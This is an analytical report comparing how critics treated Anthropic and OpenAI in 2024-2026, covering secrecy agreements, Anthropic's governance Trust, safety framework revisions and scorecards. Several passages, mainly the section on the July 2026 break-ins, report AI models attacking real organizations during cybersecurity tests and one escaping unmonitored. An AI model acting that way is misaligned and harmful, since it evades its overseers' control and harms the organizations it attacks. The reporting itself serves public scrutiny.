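Calvin published his list in October 2026, after Anthropic had responded to criticism of its leaked federal bill. Unlike Samin, he relied mainly on public acts from a single year. Zvi reprinted the list and summarized Amodei's response. The table groups Amodei's answers by type.

| Calvin's complaints | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team to design Anthropic's own chips, $500 billion in computing deals, Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks, and heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business that began before his September call for a slower pace |
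| The end of the RSP's pause commitment, and a weaker compliance framework | Necessary for flexibility |
| The letter to Congress about the break-ins, the comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft federal bill | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Calvin's strongest items are the letter and the bill, because readers can compare both texts with what Anthropic said elsewhere. His weakest is the chip team. It would help Anthropic train larger models, but it would also make the company less dependent on Amazon and Google, and that dependence is one thing that could make a long pause difficult.

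Amodei thanked Calvin and wrote that something would be wrong if a company of Anthropic's size did not face harsh criticism almost every day. His main argument was that many of the acts on the list follow from the race to the top, a strategy he has held for years and thinks works far better at the frontier. This reasonably explains the chips and computing deals, since a company cannot stay at the frontier without them. It doesn't explain the letter to Congress, which misdescribed an incident, or a bill weaker than the framework Anthropic had published four months earlier.

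It also makes one of his concessions hard to interpret. The comment about second place bluntly states the strategy he was defending, so he seems to have regretted the wording more than the idea.

**The timing of Amodei's call does not fully answer the complaint about automated research, because that work continued after September.** Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that each new Claude model "directly accelerates development of the next", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code that month. On 25 November Amodei said "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to do this fully autonomously. He had not yet said where the limit should be.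 Five days later he proposed his waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

### Checking the costly acts

Amodei answered Calvin's list with his own, claiming that the safety-minded acts that had cost Anthropic money far outweighed Calvin's complaints. His list included the clash with the Pentagon, SB 53, biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos, support for export controls, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also counted a policy essay, the company's detailed safety reports, and the planned gift of 5% of its shares.

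The Pentagon dispute is his best example. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, reported that the White House was looking for a way to calm the dispute when a memo leaked in which Amodei attacked OpenAI and called Trump a petty dictator. The memo encouraged officials to carry out their threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Amodei apologized. Anthropic's refusal was principled and harmed the company, but the memo caused part of that harm.

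His claim about SB 53 is partly right. He wrote that Anthropic had played a key role when supporting regulation was "politically perilous", and had argued for a stronger bill than the one that passed. The Decoder described Anthropic as the only major AI company to back the bill openly, and David Sacks's attack came weeks later. But the endorsement carried less risk in California, where the bill had broad support, and it cost little commercially because Anthropic already had a published safety plan. The claim that it argued for a stronger bill is harder to check, because lawmakers and companies negotiate much of a bill's text in private.

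Anthropic loses customers because its biological safeguards sometimes block legitimate scientists, and it uses computing power to check a huge number of conversations. Amodei said the company had seen concerning results in its trials and had blocked possible attempts at misuse. But he said this about two months after Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month lapse in its filters for contractors. The lapse does not cancel the effort, but anyone who credits Anthropic for the safeguards should take it into account.

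Anthropic's support for export controls is a weaker example of sacrifice. The company had filed a public submission supporting them by the summer of 2025, when Fortune (2025) quoted Nvidia accusing Amodei of lobbying for "regulatory capture" against open-source AI. Angering a major chip supplier is risky, but the controls also slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Refusing Chinese customers is a clearer sacrifice because it gives up revenue directly.

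The share gift was still a plan when Amodei cited it, and giving money to charity does not make a model safer. Zvi's claim that other considerations forced several of the listed decisions is hard to test, because he said some of those considerations were not obvious to the public.

Amodei had made a similar argument in an earlier public statement, where he wrote that there were products Anthropic would not build "even if they would make money". He also reported that the company's annual revenue rate had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. This growth supports his claim that a careful company can succeed, but it also suggests that Anthropic's restraint up to then had not been very costly.

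Even if every item on his list were a real sacrifice, the list would address only part of the complaint, because none of Calvin's nine points is that Anthropic never gives anything up. A company can lose a government contract on principle and still write a misleading letter to Congress, and people who rely on its statements about break-ins need to know about the letter.

### Coxon's resignation

Before this exchange between Calvin and Amodei, a former employee, Jacob Coxon, had taken the argument to a far larger audience. He announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused the company and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself, and warned that people building the technology believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

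Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. Evan Hubinger, who still works on safety at Anthropic, also wrote that month, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Coxon and colleagues like Hubinger therefore disagreed less about the danger than about whether someone who believed in it should keep working at Anthropic.

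Coxon's account is stronger evidence about the AI industry than about Anthropic. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reported that he had spent three years at OpenAI, working on the stage of training in which models learn from vast amounts of data, but only a few months at Anthropic. His original accusation applied equally to both companies, and he did not describe a secret incident or broken rule at either.

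He left Anthropic before his shares had fully vested, which suggests that he was sincere. He kept his OpenAI shares, which he called "blood money", and after people mocked him for this he promised to donate the shares' value to AI safety organizations. Owning part of Anthropic's main rival might have given him a reason to be harsher on Anthropic, but he criticized OpenAI in the same posts.

In November Coxon's demands became more specific. He said that Anthropic should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, and that it should lobby governments and work with other companies to ban it. Samin had mostly asked individual employees to examine their own choices, whereas Coxon wanted the company to give up a central part of its research plan.

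### The protests at the flotation

Coxon made these demands outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading. KTVU's *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* described two rallies. The first, called Stop RSI, opposed recursive self-improvement and drew former AI researchers, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns and leads the AI Futures Project. At noon a group called Stop AI blocked the entrance. Police arrested four of its members at the building owner's request and gave them citations.

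IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* put the crowd at more than 100. UA.News' *US protests target Anthropic after record IPO*, relaying the Guardian, reported about three dozen people by 11:00. Both could be right, because the second count came before the noon blockade.

About 30 people also protested in New York, but over different issues. Common Dreams' *'Stop the Tech Oligarchs'* reported that the organizers included Stop Funding Billionaires, which objected to workers' pension money propping up AI companies. Participants also raised concerns about jobs, the environment and immigration enforcement. Counting this protest with the San Francisco one would exaggerate how many people from the AI safety community had turned against Anthropic.

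Stop AI's campaigners had never treated Anthropic leniently, so their presence was not evidence of a new break either. The group's co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, had gone on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in September 2025, while another activist fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. The campaigners had used similar tactics against Anthropic's rivals. Thubron (2025), in *Activists launch hunger strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind offices*, reported that police had earlier arrested Reichstadter for chaining shut the doors of OpenAI's offices.

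### How representative the critics are

Steven Adler said that Anthropic does not speak for the AI safety community, which is fair if he meant that the company cannot represent people who openly disagree with it. He also told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". This claim is secondhand. It is also ambiguous, because if people think the first company to build superintelligence will cause a catastrophe, they will worry most about whichever company is ahead, even if they consider it the most careful.

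Adler, Kokotajlo and Coxon all worked at OpenAI, and only Coxon also worked at Anthropic. Their willingness to criticize Anthropic fits the theory that people with fewer ties to the company do so more freely. But all three had worked at a safety-minded lab as it changed, which may have given them good reason to be more suspicious of Anthropic.

Attendance at a protest is hard to interpret, as the case of the AI educator Rob Miles shows. In an October 2025 debate reported by Albergotti, he said that Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Thirteen months later he joined the Stop RSI rally. He need not have changed his opinion of Anthropic to do so, because the rally's main demand was a ban on a kind of research he already wanted everyone to avoid.

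Anthropic's supporters have made loose claims about the community too. The employee who answered Samin wrote that most people he spoke to thought the situation would be worse without Anthropic, "including MIRI employees". Someone from MIRI asked him to change this to "some" MIRI employees, since its staff disagree about many important questions. He and Adler were both describing the people they happened to talk to.

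There is no good survey of the whole community to check these impressions against. The evidence goes no further than Nolan's statement that "some prominent figures" had broken with Anthropic. The open critics were mostly campaigners, policy specialists and former lab employees, whose work gives them reasons to speak publicly. Technical researchers who think Anthropic is the best lab available have little reason to protest outside its office, so the rally would have underrepresented them however many there were.

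## Secrecy agreements and corporate control at Anthropic and OpenAI

Former employees are among the best-informed critics of any frontier lab. Until mid-2024, both OpenAI and Anthropic used contracts that could stop some of them from criticizing the company and from mentioning the restriction. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether a former employee who said nothing was bound by such a contract or simply had no complaints.

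### OpenAI's exit agreement, May 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo helped bring the terms of OpenAI's exit agreement to light by refusing to sign it when he left the company. Kelsey Piper of Vox described the agreement on 17 May 2024 (quoted in Willison 2024). It barred former employees from criticizing OpenAI for the rest of their lives and from admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

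Sam Altman apologized the next day and said he had not known about the threat to take back equity. Within a week Vox had obtained documents that made this hard to believe. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers that used equity to pressure departing staff. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed a termination letter, which the blogger Hasnain quoted from Vox, that gave people 60 days to sign a release "in order to retain" their shares. Kwon told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the company had noticed it only about a month earlier. A California employment lawyer called the threat to vested equity "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

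OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and to release former staff from one-sided agreements. People in AI safety then wanted to know which former staff had been told of their release. The forum post *OpenAI Fallout* pointed out that OpenAI could email a few people and get good press while leaving prominent safety researchers bound, because those still bound could not complain.

Another post, *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, said the company had silenced hundreds of former employees. It proposed a signal like the one used by companies that regularly state they have received no secret surveillance warrant and drop the statement if one arrives. Former OpenAI staff could confirm that they were free to speak, and the more of them who did, the stronger the evidence that those who stayed silent were not.

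In July an anonymous whistleblower asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether OpenAI's secrecy agreements illegally stopped staff from taking safety concerns to regulators, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki.

### Anthropic's severance terms, July 2024

Anthropic began removing non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements on 1 June, two weeks after Vox's first report, but did not tell the public. In July Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote there that Anthropic had also asked departing staff to make secret promises not to disparage it.

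Neel Nanda, an AI researcher who worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, confirmed this in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. He had signed a concealed clause for a cash payment, and had no equity that the company could threaten to take away. He wrote that he had "undervalued my ability to speak freely" and had not seriously considered refusing the deal. Anthropic released him from the clause when he asked.

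Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied on the forum that the company had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He accepted that the practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and said the company would not enforce the old clauses against anyone who raised safety concerns. He also invited readers to keep up the pressure.

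Most of the anger was over one sentence in McCandlish's reply, in which he regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could say they had signed. Habryka thought this was "a straightforward lie", because the agreements he knew of had plainly forbidden people from saying so. A former employee confirmed that his own agreement had been explicit, but suspected that McCandlish hadn't known about it. McCandlish answered, in a comment listed in *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, that Anthropic was not claiming it had "never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement". Habryka still wanted a plain admission.

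Readers still wanted to know how many people had signed, whether Anthropic would enforce the clauses on matters other than safety, and why it had kept quiet in May while OpenAI took the blame. The last question is the most damaging, since Anthropic had evidently recognized the problem and chosen to fix it without telling anyone.

A startup founder defended Anthropic by noting that two severance templates he had received, one from a leading investor and one from a leading law firm, contained both non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. Employers use non-disparagement clauses to avoid public disputes in which they cannot easily respond, and confidentiality clauses to keep departing employees from demanding what others received. He also cited an estimate that most startups use both clauses, but he got it by asking Claude, Anthropic's own model.

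| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | No criticism of the company, for life | No disparagement of the company |
| Secrecy | Signers could not admit the agreement existed | At least some signers could not mention the clause |
| Cost of refusing | All vested equity, often worth millions | A severance payment |
| People affected | Hundreds, by one forum estimate | No public figure |
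| How it came out | A press investigation | A forum post that former staff confirmed |
| Company's response | Apology, a promise to protect equity, and releases for former staff | New terms, freedom to disclose the clause, and no enforcement on safety concerns |

OpenAI deserved harsher criticism than Anthropic for its penalty for not signing, because it threatened to take what people had already earned, while Anthropic offered extra money as severance to those who signed. OpenAI's terms also seem to have applied to more people. Companies usually offer severance to staff they dismiss rather than to everyone who leaves, and one person who left Anthropic in 2023 said he got no such offer.

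The two companies had, however, done much the same thing on secrecy. Other startups' use of the clause is a weak defense of Anthropic, because few startups warn the public that their product might cause a catastrophe. Outsiders therefore had more need to hear from Anthropic's former staff than from those of an ordinary software company.

Both companies also left mutual non-disparagement agreements in place. One forum writer guessed that OpenAI's mutual agreements mostly cover the people who left to start Anthropic. If so, some of the people best placed to criticize OpenAI had agreed not to disparage it.

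### The campaign over OpenAI's nonprofit

The second comparison concerns who can overrule the executives. OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled its for-profit business and used that control to fire Altman in November 2023. He returned after nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the directors most concerned with safety lost their seats.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed having a public benefit corporation run its business, with the nonprofit as a shareholder. Encode supported Elon Musk's attempt to block the change in court. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, legal scholars and AI researchers asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. In May, after talks with both offices, OpenAI said that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring in October with the nonprofit in control, and a jury ruled against Musk's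 lawsuit in May 2026.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint every director of the company, and its safety committee can veto decisions on safety. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor who had studied both companies, told Gioino (2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*) that Altman had selected the current board and that nearly all the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. So the campaigners preserved the nonprofit's legal power, but the people who hold it were chosen by Altman.

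Fried draws a different lesson from 2023 than most safety advocates do. He thinks the directors had too much freedom to act against investors, and that they made OpenAI less safe by using it. He believes the new arrangement has the same fault, though he doesn't expect the current directors to do anything drastic.

### How Anthropic's Trust chooses directors

Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so it had more freedom to design its own controls. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* said in 2023 that the Trust could push leaders to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of putting speed to market first. The Trust holds Class T stock, a special class that exists to elect directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* said the Trust's share of a five-member board would grow from one seat to two and then three, as time passed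 or Anthropic raised enough money. The Trust also gets advance notice of certain major board actions.

Anthropic said from the start that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but it did not say how large. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024) argued that investors might therefore be able to remove the Trust's powers whenever it displeased them, and that the threat alone could keep trustees obedient. Stein-Perlman, who writes the website AI Lab Watch, also inferred from Anthropic's silence that the details would embarrass the company.

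One reader suggested the reverse, that strong protections might frighten investors who had just watched OpenAI's board fire its chief executive. Another doubted this because the main investors would already know the terms. Readers argued at greater length over the word "powerless". A critic of the post said that a body with limited powers still has powers, and put the chance that a simple majority of shareholders could block the Trust at under 5%. Others replied that OpenAI's directors had every legal right to fire Altman and still failed.

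Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic only to publish the agreement that governs the Trust, announce any changes to it and say what the Trust was doing, not to give the Trust more power.

He then obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware and reported the thresholds in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. Until November 2025, shareholders could approve a change to the Trust's powers either with 75% of all votes or with separate majorities of the founders, the Series A investors and the other holders of voting preferred stock. After that date, the first route required 85% of all votes, and the second required 75% approval, rather than a majority, from the founders and from the other preferred holders.

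Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's Series A round in 2021. A majority of the Series A investors could block the three-group route, no matter how much later rounds diluted their stakes. In this case, Anthropic's early ties to the safety community gave the Trust some protection, although these investors could not block a vote that reached the higher overall figure.

The charter also required 75% of the board, or four of five directors, to support any change to the powers it gave the Trust. Once the Trust had elected three directors, those three could block such a change if they sided with the Trust. Stein-Perlman later called the thresholds "super reasonable" and withdrew much of his suspicion about another clause, but he still wanted to see the unpublished agreement.

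### Legal power and actual oversight

Anthropic announced the Trust's first board appointee, the technology executive Jay Kreps, in May 2024, about eight months later than planned. Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, two of the original trustees who knew the most about AI risk, had left by then, and Stein-Perlman was concerned that the Trust had not replaced them.

In May 2025, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appointed Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, to the company's board. Advanced Television's *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025) reported that Neil Buddy Shah, the Trust's chair, praised his leadership, philanthropy and commitment to addressing the problems AI poses for society. Hastings had recently given $50 million to a college for research on AI and humanity. Critics wanted directors who understood how a model might escape human control.

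The Anthropic employee who had listed what would make him resign, including the Trust's abolition without a good replacement, also defended the Trust in detail. He wrote that executives don't control its appointments, and that it reviews changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy and receives reports on a model's abilities and safeguards before release. He called it a backstop, not a day-to-day manager. He had spent about a decade on boards and oversight committees, and was frustrated that forum critics rarely understood how such bodies normally work.

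A safety researcher accepted that the Trust had strong legal power but doubted that it used much of it. He noted that TIME had reported Anthropic's top lawyer telling investors that OpenAI's crisis could not happen at Anthropic. He found this an odd thing to advertise, since the Trust was meant to be able to overrule executives. The employee said the TIME article was wrong on several points. The researcher considered Anthropic the best governed of the companies trying to build human-level AI, but credited its executives rather than the Trust.

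He also proposed that the Trust hire its own full-time staff, that at least one trustee work full-time, and that a member of Anthropic's alignment team report to the Trust, ideally as its employee and without Anthropic shares. He suggested Amodei tell staff that he would not manoeuvre against directors who tried to remove him, and that they shouldn't either. This last proposal addresses the staff loyalty to Altman that defeated OpenAI's board. The Trust later gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, which made it slightly more independent, though it did not use that power in August 2026.

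In April 2026 Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority, 17 months after the Trust gained the right to elect a majority. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, tried to work out which directors the company was counting. He first assumed they included Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, then decided that Daniela Amodei was more likely. She is the chief executive's sister, so a majority that depended on her would be a much weaker check on him. Kreps left the board in May, which by Kingston's count left three directors appointed by the Trust and three others.

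By then the trustees were Shah, the foreign-policy expert Richard Fontaine and the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke. Zachary Robinson and Kanika Bahl, two of the three trustees in March 2025, had left, so the Trust was less closely tied to effective altruism. It still had no alignment expert, though Bernanke had endorsed a book warning that superintelligence would kill everyone.

### What the S-1 disclosed

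Anthropic's S-1 prospectus revealed how the founders cast their 50.1% of general votes. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reported that a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast the whole block, so four of them can outvote all other shareholders combined. The founders cannot elect the Trust's directors, however. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explained that the Trust can remove those directors but can dismiss Amodei only through them.

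Fried told Gioino in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Fried considered this a strength, because trustees who can lose their jobs are less likely to provoke a crisis. Zvi later reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Employees vote on such matters through a special class of shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they pledge to charity. The people expected to fund much of the safety field may therefore also help decide whether the Trust survives.

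This should reduce the fear that Amazon, Google or a Gulf fund will abolish the Trust for the sake of profit. But it also gives more power over the Trust to the executives the Trust is supposed to check, and to staff who may be loyal to them. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to defeat the board, whereas Anthropic's employees have votes.

The Trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, so it does not need an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Anthropic used the exemption to give Daniela Amodei a seat on that committee. The board's safety and risk committee consisted of Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Zvi concluded that the Trust looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

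### Why the two governance disputes differ

OpenAI's critics were trying to stop a charity from giving up control it already had, while Anthropic's critics were asking whether the control the company had promised to create was real. The first complaint is more urgent and easier to explain. OpenAI's critics could also turn to attorneys general, who have a duty to protect charitable assets, but Anthropic had no charity for them to protect. The campaign against OpenAI's plan changed it within months, whereas Anthropic made most of its disclosures about its structure because it wanted to sell shares to the public.

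The difference in legal standing does not explain why critics asked for so little. Before Anthropic went public, safety groups could have refused to praise the Trust until the company published its terms, and the reforms proposed on the forum needed no regulator's approval. The nearest equivalent to OpenAI's original plan would be a vote by Anthropic's founders and staff to take away the Trust's power to elect directors, and they have not held such a vote.

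## Testing for a double standard between Anthropic and OpenAI

People who say that Anthropic gets off lightly are usually comparing it with OpenAI. That comparison is difficult because the two companies' conduct differs. OpenAI, for example, penalised people more heavily for refusing to sign secrecy agreements, which justified harsher criticism. Anyone testing for a double standard has to allow for such differences before blaming favouritism.

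### A procedure

1. Choose pairs of similar acts, one by each company, before reading what anyone said about them. Someone who picks the pairs afterwards can pick the ones that give the answer they want.
2. Give both acts the same time window, such as 30 days, starting when outsiders could first have known about them.
3. Choose the critics in advance, preferably people who write about both companies. Record how soon each one responded, how much they wrote, how harsh they were and what they demanded.
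4. Ask whether differences in conduct explain the gap. One way is to describe each act without naming the company and have people rate how serious it is.

Any gap left after the last step could be a double standard. People outside the field, such as industrial accident investigators, would have to rate the acts, because anyone who follows AI would recognize most of them from a one-line description.

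Nobody appears to have published a count of criticism by company, and a raw count would mislead anyway. Suppose, using invented numbers, that safety writers published 60 critical posts about OpenAI and 30 about Anthropic in one year. If the OpenAI posts concerned 12 acts and the Anthropic posts concerned 5, Anthropic drew more criticism per act, with 6 posts to OpenAI's 5, despite receiving half as many posts overall.

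Averages can mislead too. If 22 of the 30 invented posts about Anthropic concerned a single leaked bill, Anthropic's other four acts drew only two each. Two readers could then do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree, one concluding that critics were harder on Anthropic and the other that they usually ignored it.

### The Preparedness Framework and the RSP

OpenAI's counterpart to the RSP is its Preparedness Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that its policy had encouraged OpenAI to adopt a broadly similar one within a few months.

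In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote its *Preparedness Framework*, which now covers three areas of capability and no longer includes persuasion. The first version defined the most dangerous level of persuasion as the ability to get almost anyone to act against their own interests.

The response was mixed. Fortune (2025) reported that several people praised OpenAI for clearer risk categories and more attention to threats such as models that copy themselves. Steven Adler objected that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those trained further for a particular use). He wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but was happy overall to see an update. Zvi's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* called the company's argument for dropping persuasion "entirely unpersuasive". Three days after the release, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch judged the new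 text "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on misalignment.

The closest match among Anthropic's revisions is version 2.0 of the RSP, from October 2024, which also loosened some rules and added others. Stein-Perlman published his reactions within a day. Forum readers then argued over the wording in detail, but few made demands. Neither company faced a campaign over these changes, so comparing the two revisions gives little sign of favouritism.

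#### Rules that depend on competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its rivals did not. OpenAI had already moved in the same direction. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's updated framework lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour.

Anthropic's change drew the angrier response. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote of betrayal, and Zvi Mowshowitz thought TIME was right to report that the company had dropped its flagship pledge. Mowshowitz summarized the new rule as a commitment to safety only while Anthropic is in the lead, "unless they change their minds again".

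The index's reviewers also demanded more of Anthropic than of OpenAI. They listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as companies that had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) reported this as a criticism of all four. But the main recommendations include restoring those commitments only for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The four recommendations for OpenAI concern other matters, such as its leaders' power to overrule its Safety Advisory Group. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

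Anthropic's conduct explains part of the gap. It had made a clearer promise than OpenAI and received more credit for it, so withdrawing the promise deserved more criticism. But the two changes pose much the same danger to the public, since either company can now cite a reckless rival as a reason to proceed. Critics who judged only the danger would have treated the two changes alike. A proper test would check how many of the people who condemned Anthropic in 2026 had objected to OpenAI's clause ten months earlier.

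Press comparisons of the two companies often pair different kinds of actions. Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*, argued that competition had weakened safety at both, citing Anthropic's rewritten RSP and OpenAI's removal in 2024 of its explicit ban on military uses. Both changes may be bad, but critics can reasonably react differently to them.

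#### Disputes over compliance

Critics have also accused both companies of ignoring their own rules when releasing a model. In February 2026, safety experts said that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk, without the required safeguards (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods. The Obsolete article made a similar complaint about Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.

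In each case the critics had good reason to complain, and the company could point to the wording of its policy. OpenAI's defence relied on a disputed reading of a rule still in force, while Anthropic's relied on an amendment that few people had noticed. Neither case is clearly worse, and critics published serious accusations against both companies.

The companies also wrote similar documents to comply with new laws. Nathan Calvin criticized Anthropic's as too weak. OpenAI (2026) published its own companion document in May, saying that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices beyond what the law required. Critics who object to keeping such practices out of the legal document should examine OpenAI's as closely as Anthropic's.

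### The break-ins disclosed in July 2026

Within about ten days in July, Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that their models had attacked real organizations during cybersecurity tests. These break-ins are the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether the AI safety community holds the two companies to different standards.

On 25 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune reported that safety experts thought the company might already have crossed its own red lines. The models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly operated on their own for days, which seemed to meet the standard OpenAI had cited in February to explain why GPT-5.3-Codex didn't need extra safeguards.

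OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach was substantial. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. By then it thought that another upcoming model, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cyber capability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold. It admitted that it had not been monitoring the model that escaped. It also required new monitoring, which adds about 20% to computing costs, for its most capable training runs.

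Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins on 30 July. The safety community's sharpest criticism came weeks later and was more about the company's letter to Congress than the break-ins. Rep. Greg Casar made the most specific early demands. The safety community seems to have been gentler with Anthropic at first, both in how quickly it criticized the company and in what it demanded.

The difference could have innocent explanations. OpenAI disclosed first, so by 30 July critics had already said much of what they thought about models escaping from tests. They could also cite a specific rule that OpenAI might have broken, and seem to have had no equally obvious one for Anthropic. Anthropic had also found its break-ins by searching its own records.

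However, Anthropic overlooked one of its four break-ins for months, so the companies' conduct may or may not explain the gap in criticism. Comparing what experts said when they criticized OpenAI that July with what they said about Anthropic the following week could help show whether they applied the same standard.

### The pairs together

| Similar acts | Who drew the harsher response | Whether conduct explains it |
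|---|---|---|
| Secrecy terms, 2024 | OpenAI | Mostly, because it threatened shares staff had earned |
| Weak checks on executives, 2023 to 2025 | OpenAI | Partly, because its charity was giving up control it already had |
| Framework revisions of October 2024 and April 2025 | Neither, clearly | No gap to explain |
| Safety rules tied to competitors, 2025 and 2026 | Anthropic | Partly, because it had made the plainer promise |
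| Disputed compliance at a model's release, 2025 and 2026 | Neither, clearly | No gap to explain |
| Investment from Abu Dhabi's MGX, 2026 | Neither | Few safety people objected to either deal |
| Break-ins disclosed in July 2026 | OpenAI, at first | Unclear |

Like the raw totals, a count of the rows would be misleading because some pairs matter far more than others. The two pairs that best support the charge of a double standard are the first weeks after the break-ins and the checks on executives, where legal differences don't explain how little critics asked of Anthropic.

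### Scorecards as a separate check

Three scorecards grade both companies on the same criteria, which gives a rough measure of conduct that doesn't depend on how angry anyone was.

| Scorecard | What it grades | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | 37 indicators of policy and practice | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) |
| SaferAI, 2025 | 65 criteria applied to each published safety framework | 34% | 33% |
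| AI Lab Watch, July 2025, sharing of risk information | What each company tells others about incidents, risks and capabilities | 35% | 32% |
| AI Lab Watch, July 2025, planning | Preparation for dangerous capabilities arriving soon | 14% | 0% |

The Future of Life Institute gave seven experts the evidence it had collected up to 3 June 2026, and they graded the companies in six areas against absolute standards, with no fixed weights for the indicators. Anthropic came first in five areas. In the sixth, risk assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, but the reviewers put OpenAI ahead for its broader tests and outside testers. Neither company scored above a D+ on preparing for existential risk. eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

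The gap between the companies looks narrower than it did in 2024. In the first edition of the index, Anthropic got a C and OpenAI a D+ or lower, according to press coverage quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that by July 2025 Anthropic had a C+ and OpenAI had passed Google DeepMind for second place. That December Anthropic and OpenAI both had a C+, though Anthropic still had the best score in every area. OpenAI's slip to a C in 2026 may mean little, since its score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 that the institute's scale assigns to a C+.

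*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study by the nonprofit SaferAI, found almost no difference overall between the two companies' written policies. Anthropic scored higher on governance and safeguards, while OpenAI scored higher on identifying and analysing risks. SaferAI gave less credit for phrases such as "may consider" than for firm commitments. It graded the RSP as it stood in May 2025, before Anthropic dropped the promise to pause, so Anthropic's one-point lead could easily have vanished since. Stelling and colleagues also warned that a company may do more or less in practice than it has written down.

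Stein-Perlman (2025) gave the companies nearly equal marks for sharing information about risks, but Anthropic a clear lead on planning. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he didn't feel great about the numbers and saw the site mostly as a collection of information.

#### The graders' own ties

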